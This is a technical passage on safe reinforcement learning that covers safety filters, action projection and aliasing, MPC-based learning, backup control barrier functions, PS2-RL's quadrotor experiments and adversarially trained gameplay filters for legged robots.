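Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest control-invariant set that contains no forbidden state, and let $\mathcal{U}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ contain the actions that are certain to keep the system in $\Omega^*$. A perfect filter $\phi$ turns every proposal into an action from $\mathcal{U}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ and leaves proposals that are already in this set unchanged. In the filtered decision problem, a proposal $a$ in state $s$ has the reward and the transition probabilities of the executed action:

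$$r_\phi(s,a) = r(s, \phi(s,a)), \qquad P_\phi(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s, \phi(s,a)).$$

The theorem has three parts:

1. Every run stays in $\Omega^*$ throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm proposes.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision problems with discounting and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
3. A policy that is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in the filtered problem, when run with the same filter, is within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy that never violates the constraint.

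Apart from technical conditions, the theorem assumes that every episode starts in $\Omega^*$, that rewards are bounded, that the dynamics, rewards and filter do not change over time, and that a perfect filter exists. Its second part also requires the algorithm's usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, to hold in the filtered problem.

The proof of the third part compares the equations for the optimal value $V$ in the two problems:

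$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{U}} \big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] \big\} = \max_{a \in \mathcal{U}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] \big\}.$$

With the filter, the agent may propose any action, but only safe actions are executed. Because the filter leaves safe proposals unchanged, the agent can take any safe action by proposing it. Choosing freely with the filter therefore allows the same executed actions as choosing only among safe actions without it, so the two problems have the same optimal value.

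In the integer example, with a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's choices at 0 have these long-run values:

| Proposal at 0 | Executed action | Value if the agent ignores the filter | Value in the filtered problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Stay | 20 | 9 |
| Stay | Stay | 18 | 9 |
| Right | Right | 17.2 | 10 |

An agent that ignores the filter expects to earn 2 at every step on the left, so it ranks going right last. An agent that learns with the filter finds that going left has the same result as staying. Once it has tried going right, it learns that going right is best. The counterexample is compatible with the theorem because its agent planned without the filter.

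The third column also shows why Gros and colleagues include the restriction in the learning rule. If the agent picked the best safe action by these values, it would still stay at 0, because staying has a value of 18 and going right has a value of 17.2. Both values assume that the agent can move to −1 later.

### What a perfect filter requires

The hardest premise to satisfy is that the filter permits every safe action. Such a filter requires the largest control-invariant set, which takes exponential time to compute on a grid. The proof also holds for a stricter filter if it can always supply an action and leaves the actions it permits unchanged, but the agent is then optimal only among the policies that this filter permits. For example, a predictive filter with a short horizon limits the cart's speed, so an agent trained with it cannot learn to reach the target faster than that limit allows.

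The theorem assumes that the filter does not change over time, which excludes many of the filters in the previous section. If the filter's model improves during training, the agent's problem changes too, and earlier experience may no longer show what a proposed action leads to. A filter that stores a plan may also treat the same proposal differently in the same state, depending on the plan. The theorem would apply to such a filter only if the state included the stored plan.

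Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on two Safety Gymnasium tasks with a simulated car. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or crossing a boundary, and in the other it had to drive fast around a circle within a boundary. The agent observed 72 variables in the first task and 40 in the second. The main filter simulated each proposed action, followed by a learned fallback policy, and accepted the action if the car came safely to a near stop within 100 steps. A second filter used only a learned estimate of whether the state was safe.

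With the simulating filter, the car never violated a constraint while the agent learned, in any of the five runs per task. The other filter allowed some violations, but fewer than CPO or an ordinary learner whose episodes ended at the first violation. Agents trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as these two. On the circle, the agent with the simulating filter learned faster and earned more than the others, probably because it spent less time on fast driving that would have ended at the boundary.

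The experiments support the claim that a filter need not reduce performance, but they do not test the theorem directly because neither filter met the theorem's definition of perfect. Training the fallback policy also took 2 million simulator steps, compared with 100,000 or 150,000 steps for learning the task. The violation counts exclude the fallback policy's training.

### When different proposals have the same result

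The theorem shows that a good policy exists in the filtered problem and that suitable algorithms will find it. But deep reinforcement learning usually improves a policy by small steps along a gradient, and projection can remove the part of the gradient needed for that improvement.

In the drone example, the filter turns (1.5, 1), (2, 1) and (10, 1) into (1, 1), so the agent gets the same reward and reaches the same next state each time. Small changes in the first number of these proposals therefore make no difference. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. They prove that when the safe set is convex, aliasing affects all unsafe proposals that lie in a perpendicular direction from the same point on its boundary.

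Here aliasing does no harm, because the agent can reach the best safe action by moving along the boundary. If it starts by proposing (2, 2), the filter executes (1, 2). The gradient with respect to the second rotor is intact, so the agent lowers the second number to 1. It then proposes (2, 1), and the filter executes (1, 1), the best safe action.

Now suppose that the best action is inside the safe set, for example (0.5, 0.5), with

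$$q(a_1, a_2) = -(a_1 - 0.5)^2 - 4\,(a_1 - a_2)^2.$$

An agent that starts at (2, 2) again ends up proposing (2, 1). The executed action (1, 1) has a value of −0.25, whereas (0.5, 0.5) would have a value of 0. But the gradient with respect to the first rotor is zero, because the filter would execute the same action if the agent proposed 1.9 for that rotor instead of 2. Changing the first rotor's proposal improves the value only if the proposal falls below 1. For a machine with a one-dimensional action, such as the cart, the whole gradient is zero in every state where the filter intervenes.

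### Projection in the environment or in the policy

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of training with a projection. If the projection is part of the environment, the learning algorithm stays the same. Its critic, a network that estimates the value of each action, has to learn the effect of the corrections from data. If the projection is part of the policy, it becomes the last layer of the policy network. The critic then evaluates only executed actions, and the algorithm differentiates through the projection to compute how the executed action changes with the proposed one.

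Gros and colleagues derived the gradient for a projection in the policy. If the policy is deterministic and the active safety limits are linear in the action, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\; M(s)\; \nabla_a A(s,a)\big], \qquad M = N N^{\mathsf T},$$

where the columns of $N$ are the directions in which the executed action can move along the active limits. $A$ is the advantage function of the policy with its projection, evaluated at the executed action. For the drone, $M$ keeps the second component of the gradient and deletes the first. Without $M$, the update would also change the network's parameters for the sake of a component that has no effect in this state, and this could worsen its proposals in others.

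Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements have the same optimal values. With exact critics, the chain rule would also give them the same gradient for a deterministic policy. In practice, a critic trained on proposals only approximates the flat region, and its errors can leave a slope that leads the agent back into the safe set. A projection in the policy removes the perpendicular component of the gradient exactly, however inaccurate the critic is, and it removes even more at a corner of the safe set, where several limits are active at once. In a navigation example by Markgraf and colleagues, where the best safe action was on the boundary, a policy trained this way still got stuck at a corner.

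The distinction disappears for algorithms such as A2C, which use a stochastic policy and a critic that estimates only the value of states. These algorithms increase the probability of proposed actions that turned out well and never differentiate through the projection. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the updates are then identical in both arrangements, but aliasing can still occur. On a pendulum task, A2C scored −177 on average with either arrangement, and the filter intervened about 170 times per episode. Adding a penalty to the policy's training objective for the distance between proposed and executed actions raised the score to between −7 and −8.

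### Giving the agent a reason to propose safe actions

The usual remedy when the projection is part of the environment is to reduce the reward in proportion to the squared correction:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r - w\,\|a - \phi(s,a)\|^2.$$

With the penalty, a proposal of (1.9, 1) in the drone example would score better than (2, 1), so the agent has a reason to move towards the safe set. In theory, the penalty does not change which behaviour is best, because an agent can always avoid it by proposing the corrected action itself. But a network that adds random noise to its proposals, or cannot represent the boundary exactly, may learn to stay well inside the safe set, which can reduce its reward.

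When the projection is part of the policy, reducing the reward does not help, because the algorithm still removes the same component of the gradient. One alternative is to add the distance penalty to the policy's training objective. This pulls proposals only to the boundary of the safe set, and it ignores later corrections that a proposal may cause. Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose a penalty critic, a second network that estimates the total of all future penalties. Its gradient does not pass through the projection, so it can move proposals into the interior of the safe set.

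The experiments involved balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor in a vertical plane, steering a robot around obstacles, and managing a building's battery and heat pump. These systems have two to six state variables. The table shows average returns with TD3, which learns a deterministic policy. Higher values, closer to zero, are better. For each remedy, the table shows the return with the best of four penalty weights.

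| Task | In environment | In environment, reward penalty | In policy | In policy, distance penalty | In policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the projection in the policy did worse than the projection in the environment on every task except the pendulum, partly because several training runs did not converge. With a remedy, it usually did as well or better. Of the two remedies, the penalty critic did better on the pendulum, the quadrotor and the building, where good actions tended to be safe. The distance penalty did better among obstacles, where the shortest route follows the boundary and pulling proposals to the boundary is enough. Results varied widely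 between runs, and choosing the best weight after seeing the results favours the methods that have a weight to tune.

The reward penalty's weight matters a great deal. On the pendulum, raising it from 0.1 to 2 worsened TD3's return from −13 to −45, while interventions fell from very few to none. For A2C on the obstacle task, the same change worsened the return from −22 to −56 and made the filter intervene more often. So the penalty does not reliably reduce the agent's need for the filter.

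For TD3, training with the projection in the policy took about 3.5 to 12.5 times as long, because the program must differentiate an optimisation problem for each update. The difference was largest for the quadrotor and the building. Markgraf and colleagues expect faster methods for differentiating optimisation problems to reduce this extra time. For now, a projection in the environment without a penalty is a reasonable first choice when computing time is limited or a suitable penalty weight is hard to find.

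Neither arrangement makes the unfiltered policy safe. A drone that proposes (2, 1) performs perfectly with the filter but violates its limit without it. In the quadrotor test, the filter corrected TD3's proposals about 194 times per episode when the filter was part of the environment and there was no penalty. With the best penalty, the filter still made 46 corrections per episode.

### Training the MPC problem itself

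Another option is to replace the neural-network policy with an MPC problem whose parameters the agent learns. Zanon and Gros (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC*, use this approach. They define the learned cost of an action as the cost of the best plan that starts with it:

$$Q_\theta(s,a) = \min_{\text{plans with } a_0 = a}\ \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^k \ell_\theta(s_k, a_k) + \gamma^T F_\theta(s_T).$$

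Every plan must satisfy tightened limits and end in a terminal set. Reinforcement learning adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the model, the constraints, and the costs $\ell_\theta$ and $F_\theta$. The policy picks the action with the lowest $Q_\theta$ among those with an admissible plan, so no filter has to replace it afterwards. In the drone example, such a controller could choose (1, 1) directly.

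The learned costs can also make up for errors in the model. Zanon and Gros cite an earlier proof that an MPC problem with enough adjustable parameters can represent the optimal policy exactly, even if its model is wrong. Their own version uses a linear model and quadratic costs, which keeps the computation manageable but limits what the policy can represent.

An ordinary learning update could make the controller unsafe by making its model too optimistic. Zanon and Gros therefore allow only parameters for which the predicted set of next states contains every transition observed so far:

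$$s_{t+1} \in \hat S_\theta(s_t, a_t) \quad \text{for all recorded } t.$$

Suppose the model predicts the next state with a margin of ±0.05, and its errors so far range from −0.02 to 0.07. The largest error exceeds this margin, so the learner has to change the model. It can shift the prediction by 0.025, and a margin of ±0.045 then covers all the data. The new set of predicted states is narrower than the old one.

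Zanon and Gros point out that, without further assumptions about the system, no finite amount of data can guarantee that a bounded set contains all future transitions. They define safety relative to the probability, given the data, that the set does contain them. If it does, robust model predictive control (MPC) keeps the system within its limits at all times, including during exploration, for which the controller solves a separate MPC problem. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption much like SafeMPC's assumption that its error bars are calibrated.

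At every step, the program has to solve the MPC problem and differentiate its solution with respect to the parameters, though it can update the parameters less often. The linear model treats any nonlinearity as a disturbance, so a strongly nonlinear system needs wide margins. Zanon and Gros note that nonlinear robust MPC would fit into the same framework but typically requires too much computation to be practical.

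### Using MPC to guide exploration

MPC can also serve as a teacher during training. Dawood's 2026 thesis, *Predictive Safety in Reinforcement Learning From MPC-Guidance to Learned Regulators*, uses it this way for robot navigation with sparse rewards, where an agent that acts at random rarely reaches the goal and so learns little. Training alternates between trajectories planned by MPC and the agent's own trial and error, and produces a small policy that runs without MPC.

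Operating without the planner saves its computing time but also removes any guarantee it provided. During training, the planner's constraints apply only to the trajectories it plans, so the agent can still have accidents in its own attempts. Good examples can make these accidents rarer by showing the agent useful behaviour early, but they don't restrict what it may try.

For teams of robots, Dawood instead keeps MPC as a filter that runs separately on each robot. The thesis reports training without collisions, and the policies also worked in larger teams and on real robots without further training. Each robot must solve a nonlinear planning problem as it moves. Fixed filters made the robots overcautious, so in another version a second learning agent adjusts the constraint parameters during operation, which reduced solver failures. If that agent can also loosen the constraints, a guarantee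 would have to hold for every setting it can choose.

The last design in the thesis replaces the solver with a learned regulator, which adjusts each action according to the risk that cost critics predict, while a separate part of the system maximises reward. Each step needs only neural-network evaluations, but safety depends on how accurately the critics predict danger, as with the safety critics described earlier.

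## Backup policies that replace explicit safe sets

A safety filter has to distinguish safe states from unsafe ones. Computing the complete safe set on a grid takes exponential time, and a predictive filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. A backup policy allows a test that needs less computation. The filter simulates the backup policy from a given state and counts that state as safe if the simulated system reaches a small certified region without a violation on the way. The states that would pass this test form an implicit safe set, which the filter never computes because it tests only the states the system is about to enter.

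### A braking car

Suppose a car approaches an obstacle and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. Its backup policy is full braking, and the certified region contains all states in which the car is stopped short of the obstacle. At 20 metres per second, the simulated car stops after 2.5 seconds and 25 metres, so the state passes the test if the obstacle is 30 metres away but fails if it is 24 metres away.

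Let $\Phi(s,t)$ be the state that the backup policy reaches from $s$ after $t$ seconds, $\mathcal{X}$ the set of allowed states, and $\mathcal{B}$ the certified region. With a simulation of length $T$, the implicit safe set is

$$\mathcal{C}_T = \{\, s : \Phi(s,t) \in \mathcal{X} \ \text{for all } 0 \le t \le T, \ \text{and } \Phi(s,T) \in \mathcal{B} \,\}.$$

This set is control-invariant for the same reason that one safe MPC plan leads to another. After the car has braked for a tenth of a second, a new simulation repeats the rest of the old one and adds a tenth of a second in the certified region.

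The set depends on the backup policy and on $T$. A policy that brakes at only 4 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop from the same speed, so the state with an obstacle at 30 metres would fail, even though harder braking would stop the car in time. If the simulation covers only 2 seconds, the car is still moving when it ends, and the state fails however far away the obstacle is. A weak backup policy or a short simulation therefore makes the filter more cautious than necessary, but the filter never approves a fatal state, provided the simulation is accurate.

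A predictive safety filter searches for any plan that leads to the certified region, so it can recognise more states as safe than a filter that simulates one fixed backup policy. Simulating the fixed policy takes less computation, and the result does not depend on whether a solver finds a solution. Modelling the car in more detail, with tyres and suspension, increases the computation for each step, but the backup policy filter still has to run only one simulation.

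### Switching between two policies

The simplest filter of this kind switches between the learned policy and the backup policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) calls a state recoverable if the backup policy can safely bring the system from that state into a known invariant set. At each step, the shield simulates the learned policy's action. If the next state is recoverable, the system takes that action, and otherwise the backup policy acts. The method assumes nothing about the learned policy, which can be an untrained network.

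*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the safety argument, which is again an induction. From a recoverable state, both the learned actions that the shield allows and the backup policy's actions lead to another recoverable state.

Suppose the car's shield decides ten times a second, and the learned action is always to hold the speed at 20 metres per second. With 28 metres to the obstacle, the shield allows this, because the car will have 26 metres left and needs 25 to stop. At the next step the car would have only 24 metres left, so the shield brakes with full force. The shield applies either the learned action or an emergency stop, even where gentler braking would be enough. Near the boundary, control can switch repeatedly between the two policies.

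Many machines cannot simply stop. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) describes a backup controller that uses a recovery policy to steer the system to an equilibrium point and a second controller to hold it there. For a drone, the equilibrium could be hovering.

### Backup control barrier functions

A backup control barrier function replaces the switch with a gradual limit on the action. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to safety filters, a key advantage of this approach is that it needs no large precomputed invariant set.

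Let $h_{\mathcal X}$ be the margin to the constraint and $h_{\mathcal B}$ a function that is non-negative exactly in the certified region. The barrier function is the smallest margin that occurs in the simulation:

$$h(s) = \min\Big\{ \min_{0 \le t \le T} h_{\mathcal X}(\Phi(s,t)),\ h_{\mathcal B}(\Phi(s,T)) \Big\}.$$

If the obstacle is the only limit that matters, $h$ for a car at speed $v$ and distance $D$ from the obstacle is $D - v^2/16$, the distance left after full braking. The previous sections derived a function like this by hand for the cart. Here the simulation computes its value, so the designers need no formula.

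The minimum has kinks, which make it awkward to differentiate. The method therefore imposes a separate condition for each moment of the simulation. Let the dynamics be $\dot s = p(s) + q(s)\,a$, and let $F_{\text b}(s)$ be the rate at which the state changes under the backup policy. The sensitivity matrix $\Psi(s,t)$ contains the derivatives of $\Phi(s,t)$ with respect to $s$, so it shows how a small change now would alter the simulated state $t$ seconds later. An action must satisfy

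$$\nabla h_{\mathcal X}(\Phi)^{\mathsf T}\big[\Psi\,(p(s)+q(s)\,a) - F_{\text b}(\Phi)\big] \ \ge\ -\kappa\, h_{\mathcal X}(\Phi) \quad \text{for } 0 \le t \le T,$$

and a similar condition, without the subtraction, on $h_{\mathcal B}$ at the end of the simulation. The bracket measures how the simulated state for a fixed moment would shift if the system took action $a$ instead of the backup action.

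For the car, with $m(t)$ as the simulated distance to the obstacle after $t$ seconds of braking, the condition becomes

$$a \ \le\ \kappa\, \frac{m(t)}{t} - 8 .$$

At 20 metres per second and with $\kappa = 4$, the strictest limit comes from the moment the simulated car stops, after 2.5 seconds. If the obstacle is 30 metres away, the simulated car stops 5 metres short of it, so the real car may keep its speed but not accelerate. If the obstacle is 26 metres away, the simulated car stops only 1 metre short, and the real car must brake at 6.4 metres per second squared or more, whereas the shield would already have required 8.

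The formula also shows why looking ahead helps. Acceleration does not immediately change the car's position, so a condition on the present distance alone would not restrict it. Acceleration does change the position a few moments later, so conditions on the simulated future distances restrict it directly.

Inside $\mathcal{C}_T$, some allowed action always satisfies all the conditions, because the backup action does. For the backup action, the bracket is zero, so the first condition only requires the simulated margins to be non-negative, which the test has established. At the end of the simulation, the certified region's own controller keeps $h_{\mathcal B}$ from falling too fast. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out that this makes the construction useful for machines with limited motors, where an ordinary barrier function may leave no permitted action.

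Designers must still choose a good backup policy and a certified region. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) uses polynomial optimisation to enlarge the certified region, while *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) expands the set while the system is running. A larger safe set or a better backup policy gives the learner more freedom.

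### Learning the backup policy

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) introduces PS2-RL, which learns the backup policy by reinforcement learning. The method first trains the backup policy, then trains the task policy with a filter built from the finished backup policy.

Only the certified region needs a conventional proof. The designers pick an equilibrium, such as hovering, approximate the dynamics around it by a linear system, and compute a linear controller $\pi_{\mathcal B}$ that stabilises it. A standard calculation then gives a matrix $P$ for which the weighted squared distance $(s-s^\star)^{\mathsf T} P\,(s-s^\star)$ from the equilibrium $s^\star$ keeps falling. Yun and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small ellipsoid of the form

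$$\mathcal{B} = \{\, s : (s-s^\star)^{\mathsf T} P\,(s-s^\star) \le c \,\}$$

lies within the limits, needs only actions that the motors can deliver, and is invariant under $\pi_{\mathcal B}$.

Outside this region, the backup policy is a neural network. It learns from a reward of 1 for entering $\mathcal B$, discounted by a factor $\beta$ for every step it takes. An episode ends when the system either enters $\mathcal B$ or violates a constraint. The value of an action follows the recursion

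$$Q(s,a) = b(s) + \beta\, c(s)\, Q\big(s', \pi(s')\big),$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $b(s)$ is 1 in the certified region and 0 elsewhere, and $c(s)$ is 1 only in allowed states outside it. Because the dynamics are deterministic, a state's value is $\beta^N$ if the policy arrives safely after $N$ steps, and 0 if it never does. With $\beta = 0.99$, arriving after 50 steps is worth 0.61 and arriving after 100 steps is worth 0.37.

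The best policy for this objective therefore arrives safely wherever it can, and as fast as possible. Speed matters because only arrivals within $T$ count towards the implicit safe set. A real network has limited capacity and learns from an average over starting states, so it may fail to arrive safely from some difficult states in exchange for arriving faster from easy ones. Yun and colleagues contrast their reward with earlier ones based on distances to the target and to the constraints, which make training sensitive to how the designers scale those distances.

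The learned backup policy does not need to be certified, because the proof depends on the simulated path it produces. If the network is badly trained, its simulations hit obstacles or fail to reach the certified region, so fewer states pass the test. If the network always accelerated the car towards the obstacle, hardly any states outside the certified region would pass, but no dangerous state would pass either. A safety critic does not offer this protection, since an error in its estimate can let the agent take a fatal action.

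This argument requires the network to be deterministic and to stay fixed, so that the simulated policy is the same one that acts in an emergency. The network may cause any number of violations while it is learning, but only in simulation. PS2-RL can train it there because it assumes the designers already know the dynamics.

### The projection layer and its theorem

In the second phase, a policy network proposes an action for the task, and a final layer replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies the backup barrier conditions. These conditions are linear in the action, so the layer solves a quadratic program, and the training algorithm differentiates through the solution. The previous section called this arrangement projection in the policy.

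The safety theorem assumes that the certified region and its controller are valid, and that every starting state lies in $\mathcal{C}_T$. Then, for any policy network, the projected policy keeps the system within its limits at every step and never commands more than the motors can deliver. This follows from the properties above, because the layer always has an available action, every available action keeps the system in $\mathcal{C}_T$, and $\mathcal{C}_T$ contains only allowed states.

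The theorem holds for both untrained and trained networks, so it gives a hard guarantee throughout the second phase, including the agent's first attempts, as long as the assumed dynamics hold. Yun and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently expressive network with the layer can approximate any continuous policy that meets the conditions. The best of these policies is the best safe policy overall only if the backup policy is good enough that some optimal safe policy also meets the conditions.

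### Cubic instead of exponential cost

For $n$ state variables, the sensitivity is an $n \times n$ matrix. Each step of the simulation multiplies it by another $n \times n$ matrix, which takes about $n^3$ multiplications, so a simulation with $N$ steps takes about $N n^3$. With 100 steps, this is 100,000 multiplications for 10 variables and 4.7 million for 36. A grid with 100 points per variable would have $10^{20}$ cells for 10 variables and $10^{72}$ for 36.

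The filter needs the sensitivity only in the directions in which the current dynamics and the $m$ actions can move the system. Computing only those directions would reduce the computation to order $N n^2 (m+1)$, which Yun and colleagues leave for future work. The time to solve the quadratic program grows linearly with the number of conditions.

The complete calculation for a quadrotor with 10 state variables took 0.62 milliseconds per decision on one graphics processor, and the quadrotor needs a command only every 20 milliseconds. UPSi, the predictive filter from an earlier section, needed at least 10 seconds for a drone with 12 variables, though it also had to plan with an uncertain, learned model.

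These figures cover running the test and the filter. They do not bound how much training a useful backup policy needs in a larger system, where the certified region may also be harder to reach. Training the quadrotor's backup policy took 40 minutes (5 million simulated steps), and training its task policy took almost 13 hours.

### A quadrotor under a ceiling

The quadrotor's state consists of its position, velocity and four numbers for its orientation. Its task is to fly a vertical loop with a radius of 1.5 metres while turning through 360 degrees. The top of the loop is at 3.5 metres, above the flight ceiling of 3 metres, so the drone cannot follow the path exactly. Yun and colleagues trained every method with 10 random seeds and tested each policy in 1,000 episodes.

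| Method | Safe episodes | Position error (m) | Worst violation (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with a low penalty | 47.3% | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| SAC with a high penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 | 0.004 |
| SAC with a Lagrangian multiplier | 58.6% | 1.94 | 1.79 |
| CPO | 70.0% | 10.62 | 2.41 |
| CBF-RL | 100% | 3.71 | 0 |
| Model predictive shielding | 100% | 1.99 | 0 |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 1.34 | 0 |
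| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.59 | 0 |

SAC is a widely used model-free algorithm, and CBF-RL trains with an ordinary barrier function as its filter. Each position error is an average over the middle half of the seeds.

Four methods were completely safe, so PS2-RL's advantage is combining safety with accurate flight. Its position error was less than a third of the shield's, although the shield could simulate slightly further ahead. The filter in CBF-RL could correct only the thrust, because turning the drone affects its height too indirectly for that barrier function. Yun and colleagues also capped the filter's corrections at the motors' limits, so CBF-RL has no proof of safety despite its perfect record.

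High-penalty SAC's worst violation was only 4 millimetres, but its position error was almost twice that of PS2-RL. CPO's error of more than 10 metres in a two-second flight suggests that it hardly learned the task, so its result is weak evidence of how a well-tuned version would perform. Yun and colleagues matched the baselines' settings to those of PS2-RL where they could, but those settings may not suit every algorithm.

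Zero violations in 10,000 independent episodes would put the true violation rate below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. These episodes were less varied than independent ones would be, since the starting positions differed by at most 0.1 metres in each direction and each flight lasted about 2.1 seconds. The results also cover only trained policies. The claim of safety during training and on longer flights therefore depends on the theorem.

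From states relevant to the task, the learned backup policy reached the certified region in 84% of cases, compared with 60% for the hand-designed policy. Close to the ceiling, the rates were 69.3% and 35.5%. The drone could therefore fly nearer to the ceiling, and its position error fell from 1.34 to 0.59 metres.

Another experiment, using the seed with the most accurate flight, showed that the layer provided the safety and that training with it made the flight more accurate. Without the layer, the policy that had trained with it crossed the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes, by 0.49 metres on average, because it had learned to rely on the layer's corrections. When Yun and colleagues added the layer to a policy that had trained without any constraint, all episodes were safe, but the position error was about 0.91 metres, compared with 0.50 for the policy that had trained with the layer.

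Adding two side walls raised the number of conditions per decision from 110 to 312. After retraining, all 10,000 episodes were again safe, with a position error of 0.74 metres. Each decision took about a third longer.

### How much of the safe set the test recovers

One lane-keeping task has only three state variables, so the implicit set can be compared with an exact calculation. The vehicle had to follow a curve that swings 2.5 metres to either side, while staying within 1.8 metres of the centre and within 60 degrees of the lane's direction. In 1-second simulations, 33% of the states outside the certified region passed the test with the learned backup policy, compared with 23% for a hand-designed one. When a separately trained policy was simulated for 3 seconds, the implicit set covered 98.2% of the largest control-invariant set, as computed on a grid for a speed of 5 metres per second.

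So the implicit safe set need not be much smaller than the largest safe set. The same comparison is infeasible for the quadrotor because the grid would be too large.

PS2-RL was also safe in every episode of this task, with an average sideways error of 0.53 metres. Lagrangian SAC followed the curve equally well but stayed safe in only 30.0% of episodes. The shield was safe in 97.8%, which is surprising for a method with a safety proof. Yun and colleagues suspect that rapid switching near the boundary caused the failures. The starting states may also have contributed, because the tests used only those from which PS2-RL's backup policy could recover, and the shield used a different backup policy.

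### What the guarantee depends on

The simulation must predict the real system correctly. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, it needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, but a simulation that assumes a dry road predicts 25. The filter would then approve states from which a crash is certain. PS2-RL's theorem assumes known, deterministic dynamics that are linear in the action. Yun and colleagues suggest using a differentiable simulator where no formulas exist, but the conditions would then be approximate and need an additional margin. They have not yet tested the method on a real machine.

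The starting state must lie in the implicit safe set. For the quadrotor, the program tested each candidate starting state and discarded those that failed. This filtering would not help a real drone that someone switches on outside this set.

The program also checks the simulated path only at intervals, 0.02 seconds apart for the quadrotor. A car travelling at 20 metres per second moves 2 metres between checks made every 0.1 seconds, so its simulation could miss a collision with a wall 1 metre thick. *SafeSpace* (2026) notes that the set defined by such checks is a relaxation of the true safe set, so it can contain unsafe states. Yun and colleagues rely on earlier results that remove this problem if the dynamics are smooth enough and the controller acts fast enough. The dynamics are less obviously smooth where the backup policy switches from the network to the linear controller, because the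 action can jump there.

For the quadrotor, Yun and colleagues checked that the certified ellipsoid stays half a metre below the ceiling and that its controller respects the motor limits. The proof also requires the ellipsoid to be small enough that the drone stays inside it under the true, nonlinear dynamics, but they report no check of this for the size they chose.

PS2-RL therefore extends a hard guarantee to a larger system, but it does not solve the problem of exploring unknown dynamics, because the designers specify which actions are dangerous. The agent explores only to find which actions earn a high reward.

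Some variants do not require an exact model. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) subtracts a safety margin from the simulated distances to allow for bounded disturbances. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a learned model and its error bars to simulate the backup policy, and accepts states from which recovery is highly probable. These simulations take up most of the training time if the shield runs at every step.

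### Legged robots and simulated opponents

A walking robot has far more state variables than the quadrotor, 30 to 50 according to *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024), and must cope with slippery ground and unexpected pushes. Earlier filters for such robots used simplified models that are valid only near a normal gait, so a strong push could move the robot into states the models didn't cover.

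With disturbances, a single simulation no longer proves that an action is safe, because the real robot may encounter a different disturbance. The filter in *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) simulates the learned fallback policy, surrounds the predicted path with reachable sets that contain every path the disturbances could produce, and approves an action only if these sets avoid all obstacles. In a demonstration with a car, this filter was more cautious than one based on an exact reachability calculation, intervening about five times as often.

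The gameplay filter keeps the learned fallback policy but replaces the reachable sets with a single simulation. Before deployment, two networks are trained against each other. The fallback policy is trained to bring the robot to a stable stance without falling, and an adversary is trained to make it fall by pushing its torso with up to 50 newtons of force. During operation, the filter simulates the task policy's proposed action followed by the fallback policy, with the adversary pushing throughout. If the simulated robot reaches the stable stance in time, the task policy continues. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over. The model has 36 state variables and 12 actions.

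One match against the worst possible opponent would be enough, because a strategy that beats it also beats every other opponent. But the trained opponent only approximates the worst one. If it misses an attack that would topple the robot, the filter approves a state from which the backup policy can't prevent a fall. Backup policies need no certificate because a bad one fails in simulation, but a weak opponent makes the simulation look safer than reality. The filter also depends on how accurately the physics simulator models the robot and its contact with the ground.

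The evidence for it therefore comes from tests on a Spirit S40 robot. In one test, people pulled on a rope while the robot walked. With this filter, the robot stayed upright in 7 of 10 runs, compared with 4 for a filter that used only the learned critic and none for the walking policy alone. It withstood 33 of the 35 tugs that stayed within 110% of the 50-newton limit, and the weakest pull in a failed run peaked at 52.7 newtons. On uneven ground, which training had not included, it completed all 10 runs safely, while the other two methods completed 5 each. However, it took 41 seconds to reach the goal, compared with 16 for the unfiltered policy in its successful runs.

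On a Unitree Go2, the filter was safe in 8 of 10 runs and the manufacturer's controller in 7, a difference too small to mean much. Each was safe in all five of its runs with pulls within the limit. Nguyen and colleagues caution against fine comparisons because a person can't repeat a rope pull exactly.

Training a fallback policy against an opponent seems to help. A policy trained with random disturbances withstood no more than 43 newtons from one direction, while one trained against an opponent withstood at least 100 newtons from every direction tested. Random disturbances rarely include the worst case, and they include it less often as the number of ways to disturb the robot grows.

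Another simulation result supports the requirement to end in a certified region. With this requirement, the filter had no failures at any simulated match length, and shorter matches only made it more cautious. When the filter checked only that the robot did not fall during the match, and not that it ended in a stable stance, short matches led to more failures than using no filter.

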